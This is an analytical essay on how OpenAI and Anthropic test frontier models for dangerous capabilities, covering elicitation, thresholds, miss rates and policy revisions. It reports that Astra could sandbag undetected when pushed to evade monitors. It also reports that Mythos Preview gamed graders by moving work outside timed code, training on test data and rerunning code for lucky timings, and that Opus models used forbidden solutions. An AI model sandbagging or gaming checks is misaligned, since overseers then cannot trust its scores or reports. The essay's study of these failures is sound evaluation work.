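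OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can build or adopt tests that closely track the risk. Self-replication, which ARC looked for in GPT-4, used to be part of a tracked category. In 2025 OpenAI moved it to a list of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds, because it thought the threat model was not yet mature enough. Sandbagging is on the same list. OpenAI promised to keep developing tests for these abilities, so the omission may be temporary. For now, a model can pass every required test without anyone having checked it for self-replication or sandbagging.

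### Scalable Evaluations and Deep Dives

OpenAI calls the compulsory tests Scalable Evaluations. They are automated proxy tasks. For each one, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score at which a model may have reached a capability threshold.

The optional studies, called Deep Dives, are meant to check what the automated tests have found. They can include red teaming by human experts, consultations with specialists, laboratory studies in biology and assessments by outside evaluators.

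OpenAI divided its testing this way because it was releasing models more often. Advances in reasoning had let it improve models with less new training, and it wanted tests that could keep up. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a growing automated suite and says OpenAI will continue its expert-led studies to make sure the suite is "measuring the right things". This division is reasonable because a laboratory study with human volunteers can take months, and the model may be out of date by the time it ends.

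The framework also sets a fairly high standard for elicitation. OpenAI aims to approximate what a determined adversary could get from the model, so it uses the strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model as a lower bound". It promises to account for this uncertainty but does not say how much to add to a score.

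AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to using a lower bound, because the whole point of testing for a dangerous ability is to establish an upper bound. It suggests adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of what better elicitation would add to the score. If the indicative threshold is 60% and OpenAI thinks better elicitation could add 15 points, a score of 45% would count as crossing the threshold.

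A buffer is hard to size, though. In AISI's hacking example, a larger token budget alone could raise a success rate from 5% to 30%. A buffer of 25 percentage points would cover that case, but it would also flag many harmless models. A stated buffer would still be better than an unstated one, because outsiders could compare it with the gains from later elicitation.

### Who decides on a Deep Dive

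After the automated tests, staff compile the scores and any noteworthy observations into a Capabilities Report. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. OpenAI lists three things the SAG can do next:

- It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards.
- If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action.
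- It can ask for a Deep Dive because it needs more evidence.

The SAG can weigh other evidence alongside the scores, so no score automatically triggers safeguards or clears the model. It also has discretion over Deep Dives when the automated tests suggest that a model is near the Critical threshold, where a mistake would matter most. The framework's introduction mentions "periodic" deeper studies but sets no interval or minimum number. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the SAG. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

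Outside testing is also optional. OpenAI works with independent evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. According to AI Lab Watch, the 2023 framework promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the results, but OpenAI ignored that promise. On this view, the new wording is weaker but more honest.

### How the order of tests affects missed dangers

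The rule for choosing which models experts study can matter more than how good the experts are. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that over many years OpenAI tests 100 models that have crossed a threshold. The automated suite misses 30 of them, and an expert study would catch 80% of those 30.

| Which models experts study | Missed models that experts see | Missed models that experts catch | Dangerous models still missed |
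|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the suite flags | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| A random quarter of releases | 7.5 | 6 | 24% |
| Every release | 30 | 24 | 6% |

If experts study only flagged models, they never see the 30 dangerous models that the suite missed, so even perfect experts would leave the miss rate at 30%. They can clear harmless models that the suite flagged by mistake, which spares OpenAI from adding safeguards it doesn't need. But they might also clear some dangerous models, and if they cleared one in ten of the 70 that the suite flagged, the miss rate would rise to 37%.

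The benefit of studying a random quarter of releases grows with each release if the suite has a lasting blind spot. Suppose four models in a row have a dangerous ability that the suite cannot detect. Each model has a 25% chance of an expert study, and each study has an 80% chance of finding the ability, so the chance of discovery is 20% per release. If the studies are independent, the chance that experts have found the ability after four releases is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If experts study only the models that the suite flags, the chance is zero. The random back-checks in Gujarat worked similarly, except that the auditors knew about them and changed their behaviour, which a test suite cannot do.

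OpenAI's rule falls between the rows of the table. The SAG can request a study of any model, including one with low scores. Suppose half of the 30 missed models score just below the indicative threshold and the SAG sends those to experts. The experts would catch 12, leaving a miss rate of 18%. That is better than studying a random quarter, and it may also be cheaper if few harmless models score in the same range. But it works only for abilities that the suite partly measures. A model can be dangerous in a way that no test covers and score far below the threshold.

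A Deep Dive can reveal a fault in the automated test suite, so a study of one model may lead to better tests for later models. OpenAI can also run its tests during development, which gives it more time to notice a rising score.

Some features make a miss more likely to persist. Under the framework, smaller or adapted models made from one that OpenAI judged below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. If the suite was wrong about the original, the same mistake may carry over to the models made from it. The 80% figure is also optimistic if the experts use the same scaffold as the suite or think of the same routes to harm. If they caught only half of the missed models, studying every release would still leave a miss rate of 15%. And when a launch date is close, a committee that leadership appoints may be reluctant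 to order a study that takes months, particularly if the scores mean it doesn't have to.

### The dispute over testing time

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published the new framework, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who described testing as less thorough than before, with fewer resources.

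The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3. Some had less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A former technical employee had also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, or snapshots, of its models. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the models it released.

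Calendar time is a poor measure of how good the testing was. GPT-4's six months of testing ended before ARC had tested the final version. Software can also run thousands of tasks at once, so a week of automated testing may cover more than a month of manual work did in 2023. Reading transcripts, noticing something odd and trying a different approach are much harder to speed up. Both sides could therefore be right. Knowing how many hours experts spent on each model would help settle the matter, but the press accounts don't give that number for either period.

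The complaint about fine-tuning is more specific. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models given extra training for particular kinds of misuse, but according to the *Financial Times* account in The Decoder, it had done this only for older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o could do one biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI responded that nobody had set a standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

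AI Lab Watch likewise found that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning commitment in the 2023 framework. The 2025 version requires less, giving fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. That makes sense if the only threat is a user who cannot train the model, but not if someone might steal the weights. Experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues suggest that without fine-tuning, testers could miss abilities that prompting doesn't elicit, however many weeks they have.

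### What OpenAI ran for o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in the same month as the new framework, were the first models it assessed under that framework. In the system card, OpenAI says it ran scalable evaluations throughout training and then a final automated sweep on the versions it was about to release. It also trained helpful-only versions and tried different scaffolds and prompts. The SAG decided that neither model had reached High for any of the three tracked abilities.

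The biology results were close. OpenAI used four sets of questions.

| Biology test | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on five stages of making a biological weapon | none given | helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage; nearing saturation |
| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments | average score 40% | both models scored higher |
| 108 short answers on faulty laboratory protocols | expert median 42%, consensus 54% | all versions below the consensus; one above the median |
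| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | both models between the two |

OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and said several tests suggested they were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. A result this close to the High threshold seems a good reason for a Deep Dive. The threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model, but all four tests consisted of questions put to the model, so an uplift trial would have been a more direct measure. OpenAI did add safeguards that the framework did not require for these models, which reduced the potential harm from a mistake about the threshold.

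For hacking, OpenAI gave each model 12 attempts at more than 100 CTF challenges. At the professional level, o3 solved 59% and o4-mini 41%. OpenAI judged these scores too low for High, but its account of the challenges does not include the score that would have been enough. An indicative threshold limits a company's discretion much less if readers can't see it. The simulated networks gave clearer evidence. No model could complete either network, even with hints, although both new models succeeded when OpenAI gave them part of the solution in code.

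Outside groups, including METR, also tested the models. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, which supports OpenAI's judgement. The American and British government institutes both tested biological and hacking abilities, and the British one also tested chemistry and autonomy.

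It is unclear whether any of this counted as a Deep Dive. The framework lists independent assessments as possible Deep Dives, but OpenAI describes these under the heading of third-party assessments, not as studies that the SAG requested to check the suite. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing for major releases, but not to saying which studies the SAG requested or which it considered and rejected. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often experts check a model that has passed the automated tests, which is the most important number in the calculation above.

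### Astra in August 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models were well past those hacking scores. The company had treated one of them as High for hacking since February. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days "in addition to expert assessments".

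The wording shifts the burden of proof. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had crossed the threshold, but it acted because it could no longer rule that out. This is how a rule-out test should work when a model does well. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent.

The framework gave OpenAI no ready plan for this situation. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) still described the update as future work. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and was holding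 back its largest planned run. It acknowledged needing a broader approach than the existing framework.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Claude Mythos Preview had fully exploited only about half of the browser flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in the same browser software that had become public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two unreported flaws.

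The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, so even a perfect score on known ones would not have shown whether Astra reached it. Experts therefore directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

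These results are much closer to the definition than any benchmark score. Applying the definition still takes some judgement, because it refers to "many" systems and no human intervention. In its announcement, OpenAI describes two systems but doesn't say how much the experts steered the model. Any error was probably on the side of caution.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning, with what it considered sufficient safeguards. Automated tests had given a quick signal, and experts had then gathered the evidence the tests could not provide. But this was an easy case for OpenAI's system, because the model was strong enough to do well on the suite. The case shows that OpenAI can confirm a positive result, but not how often the suite misses a dangerous model. OpenAI could learn that only by having experts study models with unremarkable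 scores.

OpenAI had already acknowledged the limits of fixed tests in July, when its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed.

Astra's results are also a reason to be more careful with low scores in future. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without being caught. OpenAI found this only in adversarial settings, and a model that sandbags when told to may never do so otherwise. For sandbagging, the 2025 framework suggests either better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. An upper estimate would provide the safety buffer that the framework otherwise lacks.

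### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, not just test scores, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

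A safety case could correct one weakness of the 2025 framework, which lets the SAG accept low scores and recommend no further action. A safety case would have to explain why low scores mean that the model is safe, including why the elicitation was good enough and why the tests missed no important route to harm. If nobody had investigated these questions, reviewers would have a specific reason to request an expert study. But a company can also fill in a safety case by copying most of the last one.

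On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a three-stage process: research, staff use, and public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment. Before and during staff use, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For public release, OpenAI adds further protections against misuse. The company has also begun to embed assessors from outside groups, and it has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations.

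The earlier review matters because a capable model can do harm before the public has access to it. Under the 2025 framework, most testing led up to external release, but it also covered major agents that only staff would use.

A second review helps mainly when it uses different evidence from the first. If OpenAI ran the imaginary suite with the 30% miss rate before staff use and again before release, the second run would mostly miss the same models as the first. A different test with the same miss rate but independent errors would reduce the combined rate to 9%. Staff use provides different evidence because employees give a model long, varied tasks that no test designer wrote. It is most likely to reveal abilities that come up in ordinary work, such as programming and finding ways around a restriction. Employees have little reason to ask a model for help with a biological weapon, so for that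 danger OpenAI still depends on its question sets and on the SAG's willingness to order an expert study.

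## Anthropic's scaling policy: testing under a binding threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a committee decides what a low score means. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, left less to discretion because it set out in advance what the company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was to pause.

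### Test intervals and the safety buffer

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. The ASL-3 safeguards were for models so capable that even a little misuse could be catastrophic. They were meant to prevent that misuse and to protect the models' weights from theft by anyone other than a government.

According to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company tested a new model for dangerous abilities once the model had used four times as much compute as the last one tested. It also retested its most capable model every three months, since fine-tuning can improve a model without much further training.

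Anthropic called an ability too dangerous for its existing safeguards a "red line". Red-line tests were hard to build, so it used easier "yellow line" tests, chosen so that a model that failed them would also fail the red-line tests. A yellow-line test of self-replication might skip registering a misspelt version of a company's web address. If a model passed a yellow-line test, Anthropic had to pause until it had stronger safeguards or had shown with new tests that the model was still below the red line.

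Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous one. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficient the training methods are. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient make a ninefold increase.

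Because the next test was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, the sixfold buffer left a margin of only 1.5 times. Suppose a model trained with one unit of effective compute fails every test, and the testers conclude that the dangerous ability won't appear before six units. If better elicitation would have improved the model as much as extra training would, the ability will appear sooner than they expect.

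| Gain the testers missed, in effective compute | Where the ability really appears | When that happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 units | after the next test |
| 1.5 times | 4 units | as the next test falls due |
| 3 times | 2 units | before the next test |
| 5 times | 1.2 units | soon after the first test |
| 20 times | 0.3 units | before the first test |

AISI estimated that elicitation can add as much capability as five to twenty times more training compute. Testers who missed all of that gain would have little or no buffer left. Good testers would capture much of it, so the real loss should be smaller. The conversion to compute is also rough, because a better scaffold may help a lot with hacking and hardly at all with biology.

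Anthropic's teams thought further gains were quite likely. After testing Claude 3 Opus in 2024, they informally estimated what three more months of elicitation work could achieve without further pretraining. They gave the model a 30% chance of reaching the yellow line for self-replication, 30% for at least one of the weapons tests, and 5% for hacking. The chance of at least one of these was therefore between 30% and 65%, depending on how much the same improvements would help in all three areas. An Anthropic employee argued that this was no reason to stop, since the yellow lines were already cautious, and that tying a pause to such estimates would risk distorting them.

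### The lapses of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0 and disclosed where it had fallen short of the first one. The list, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page, has four entries:

- Testers finished the latest round three days after the three-month limit.
- They replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, which arguably required a change to the policy first.
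- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques "such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting".
- In one domain, testers had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Best-of-N means picking the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to reason step by step first.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. That is plausible for models of the time, but Anthropic based the judgement partly on the tests in question, so the judgement isn't independent evidence that the missing techniques made little difference.

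Anthropic ran the tests three days late, and the testers used the extra time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it had found that the shorter schedule made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This finding comes from the company that ran the tests, so it is fairly direct evidence that a routine reduced elicitation effort.

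Anthropic doesn't explain why testers left out best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, so we can't conclude that the schedule was the cause. Researchers knew both techniques well by 2024. Asking a model to reason first can take one line in a prompt, and best-of-N needs only more attempts and a way to choose between them. Anthropic's routine needed more flexible dates and stricter rules about method. A form with a box for each technique would probably have caught the omission, and Anthropic adopted a similar remedy when it began tracking such gaps systematically.

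Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't confidently predict how ability would grow with compute, so testers had relied on observation and rough guesses. A checklist could not have supplied the missing sixfold buffer, because testers would have had to tick the box without a reliable prediction or invent a number.

Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation, and instead required testers to match the effort they expected from real adversaries. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a written case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Five months earlier, in its *Reflections*, Anthropic had defended setting the decisive results in advance because this helped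 resist commercial pressure to relax standards. Both arguments are sound, and version 2.0 gave up some protection against that pressure in return for better tests.

### Applying ASL-3 without proof of danger

The written case put the burden of proof on Anthropic. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company decided that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. It had not shown that the model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make such a weapon, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. These include classifiers (models that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the classifiers, and tighter security for the weights.

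A gate like this requires more protection when testers are unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold. Weak elicitation is therefore less dangerous if the testers know it is weak, but if they wrongly trust a low score, they will still clear the model.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy, wrote in February 2026 that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite nine months of further work and a large randomised trial. A rule that required proof of danger would have left the model without these safeguards for that whole time. But the danger may not have existed, and Karnofsky was unsure whether the protection against misuse had been worth all the effort.

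Anthropic could also err on the side of caution and still sell the model, because it was able to put the safeguards in place. The company had also made the security standard easier to meet that month. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That is a fair argument, but the standard Anthropic met was weaker than the one it had published earlier.

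Adopting a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that became version 3.0. He says the pressure came from the next thresholds up, which covered more advanced weapons work and AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood that these thresholds would require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development,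 possibly for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky thought it would also have done the public little good, because competitors would have carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that systems lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

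Karnofsky is not a neutral source, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used the pressure as one of his arguments for a new policy. But Anthropic had described a related difficulty two weeks earlier, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. It warned that such decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Pressure can more easily affect such subjective judgments.

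Pressure of this kind can weaken a test without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each week of skilled elicitation has an independent 20% chance of revealing it. The procedure requires one week, and the testers could choose to spend four more. They would find the ability 20% of the time if they stopped after the first week and 67% of the time if they used all five. Either way, they could truthfully report that they followed the procedure.

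When one success is enough to cross the threshold, extra weeks of testing can only turn a negative result into a positive one. A company that wants to avoid a positive result therefore has a reason to skip them, and its staff may sincerely feel that the model has had a fair test. Skipping the required week would leave a record, as the three-day delay did, but nobody has to disclose an experiment that nobody planned, so optional searching is the easiest to cut. Karnofsky gives no example of this at Anthropic. He describes pressure on what people declared, and the effect on their searching is an inference from the incentives.

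A company could counter this by making more of the search mandatory or by making a positive result less burdensome. Anthropic chose the second option.

### Version 3.0 and the Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to determine whether a model had reached each threshold, and finding that it had could stop development. The new policy still lists thresholds, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the industry recommendations because, if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

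Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

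The company must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. There it describes, for each threat, the evidence about its models' abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It also states whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and why the benefits justify the risks. Test scores thus become part of a graded judgement of risk, such as "low" or "very low". The reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already assessed. A test tied to public release could miss these models.

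This format makes it easier to admit that a test is weak, because the admission doesn't by itself trigger a pause. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. One goal was to match or beat the combined results of all participants in Anthropic's bug bounty at finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic did this in October 2026 with an automated system. If so, it has made one narrow kind of inventive attack routine. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the system tests safeguards rather than the model's capabilities.

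### The dispute over looser judgement

Critics of version 3.0 feared motivated reasoning, in which people settle on the conclusion they want and then find arguments for it. Outsiders can notice when a company crosses a fixed threshold and carries on, but they have more trouble challenging its use of the word "low". Some critics also felt that Anthropic had broken a promise, because employees had told them that the old policy would bind the company. They argued that Anthropic had never really been committed if it could remove a commitment whenever it became inconvenient.

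Karnofsky accepted that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but replied that rigid ones also distort judgement when the consequences are so severe that nobody wants to trigger them. He expected staff to find it easier to be honest in a Risk Report, which only has to describe the risk. He also thought the old policy had worked mainly by making its goals public and embarrassing to miss, and less through the threat of a pause. He conceded that nothing in the new text forces a company to write a good report, but said outsiders can compare one company's reports with another's.

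Karnofsky's argument is strongest for the highest thresholds, because a rule offers little protection if the company will rewrite it before obeying it. The argument is weaker for ASL-3, where, by his own account, pressure from the old policy led researchers to prioritize the classifiers and got Anthropic to a level of protection it would not otherwise have reached. Making a positive result less burdensome for the company also removes the reason to avoid searching, but testers still need time, staff and a reason to search hard. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises "significant effort" without saying how much.

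Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the Risk Report did not adequately support this claim.

### Later revisions and the research threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

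| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
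| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report |

A model meets the AI research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubled progress means roughly 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and kept progress steady. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found hard to define.

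The August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models up to 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. Nothing public shows that the change affected the report's conclusion, but a company that writes, interprets and revises its own threshold will attract suspicion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but he wants them to honour it anyway.

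The August result was close to the twofold threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold, while METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's wider assessment, which estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, reporting only whether the acceleration has reached 2 conveys very little, which supports the change to graded reports.

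On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Karnofsky's argument would predict that Anthropic would declare a positive result before its released models had shown one, once such a result no longer forced a pause. But the declaration may also be explained by METR's assessment, published five days earlier, or by the legal reasons a company selling shares has to disclose its risks.

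On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's plan for the research threshold includes keeping detailed logs of AI development, assessing its models' alignment and publishing Risk Reports with outside review, but it does not include a pause in releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development but still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no leading AI company would significantly pause or slow development by itself because of a policy like this one. Anthropic's pause applies to general release, and the company can end it at any time.

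## Claude Mythos Preview: one release assessment in detail

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its first under version 3 of the scaling policy. The company had decided against a general release because of the model's hacking ability, so its tests of AI research and biology did not determine that decision. But it ran both quick automated tests and slow expert studies on the model, and published the results alongside its own benchmarks.

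Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and acknowledged that this conclusion involved judgement. Mythos Preview had saturated many of the tests with the clearest scoring, so the remaining evidence was noisier or more subjective.

### The AI research suite

Anthropic had built a suite of engineering tasks to find out whether a model could automate AI research. The tasks included speeding up the training of a small language model, forecasting a time series, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move, and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. For most tasks, Anthropic estimated how many hours a skilled person would need to reach a given score.

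The suite was a rule-out test. Passing it removed one reason to think that a model couldn't replace a researcher, but did not show that the model could, because research also involves choosing problems, working for weeks without clear instructions and noticing when a result is wrong.

By April that reason no longer applied. Mythos Preview passed the four-hour and eight-hour marks on every task, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. On the third, the compiler passed 77.2% of the harder checks, short of the 90% mark. In a second suite, based partly on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, a score below 0.6 was supposed to rule out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604, and Mythos Preview scored 0.65.

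One failure is enough to rule out a capability if the failed task is necessary for it. Anthropic did not make this argument from the compiler result. It would have been weak, because people can do a lot of AI research without writing a compiler.

Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the training task, it moved the real work outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the runs its software flagged, and staff checked the highest-scoring runs by hand.

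### The kernel task with two scaffolds

One task in the suite shows how much a score can depend on the scaffold. The model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does much of the heavy calculation in an AI system. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold speedup would take a person about 1 hour, a 200-fold speedup 8 hours, and a 300-fold speedup 40 hours.

| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup | Equivalent human work |
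|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | standard | 252-fold | over 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 190-fold | just under 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | experimental | 427-fold | over 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | standard | 399-fold | over 40 hours |

The experimental scaffold multiplied the best result for Opus 4.6 on this task by about 2.2. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on the standard scaffold multiplied it by 2.1, so the better scaffold improved the result about as much as the next model did. Whether Opus 4.6 passed a release gate set at eight hours of human work would have depended on the scaffold.

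The scale also magnifies elicitation losses near the top. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. A tester who elicits only a 200-fold speedup from a model capable of 300-fold could therefore report 8 hours instead of 40.

The choice of scaffold did not decide the official result for Opus 4.6, because the model's average with the standard scaffold already exceeded Anthropic's 100-fold pass mark. The extra elicitation still had an effect. In its February Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic read the 427-fold result as a sign of "some capability overhang", meaning ability that the usual tools did not bring out. It called the case for ruling out the next threshold more tenuous than for any previous model. It still judged that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but it wrote the report on sabotage risks that a positive finding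 would have required.

Anthropic lists no result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold. If the scaffold had helped that model as much as it helped Opus 4.6, the speedup would have been about 900-fold. It could have been much less, because the hardware limits how fast any kernel can run, but 399-fold is a lower bound either way.

A best score is also a noisy measure, which may be why Opus 4.5 beat its successor with the standard scaffold. Mythos Preview exploited this kind of noise in a separate task for Anthropic's staff. After optimising a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky timing. The program's typical time was 7.58 microseconds, and Mythos Preview recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. This 1.4% improvement is far too small to explain a doubling, but a routine that keeps only the best score would accept it.

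Cheating could matter more. Opus 4.6 repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test. Anthropic had first found the same behavior in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts by hand, and it caught the behavior in Opus 4.6 with a new automated comparison of runs. Once people had noticed the problem, software could check every run for it.

### The capability trend

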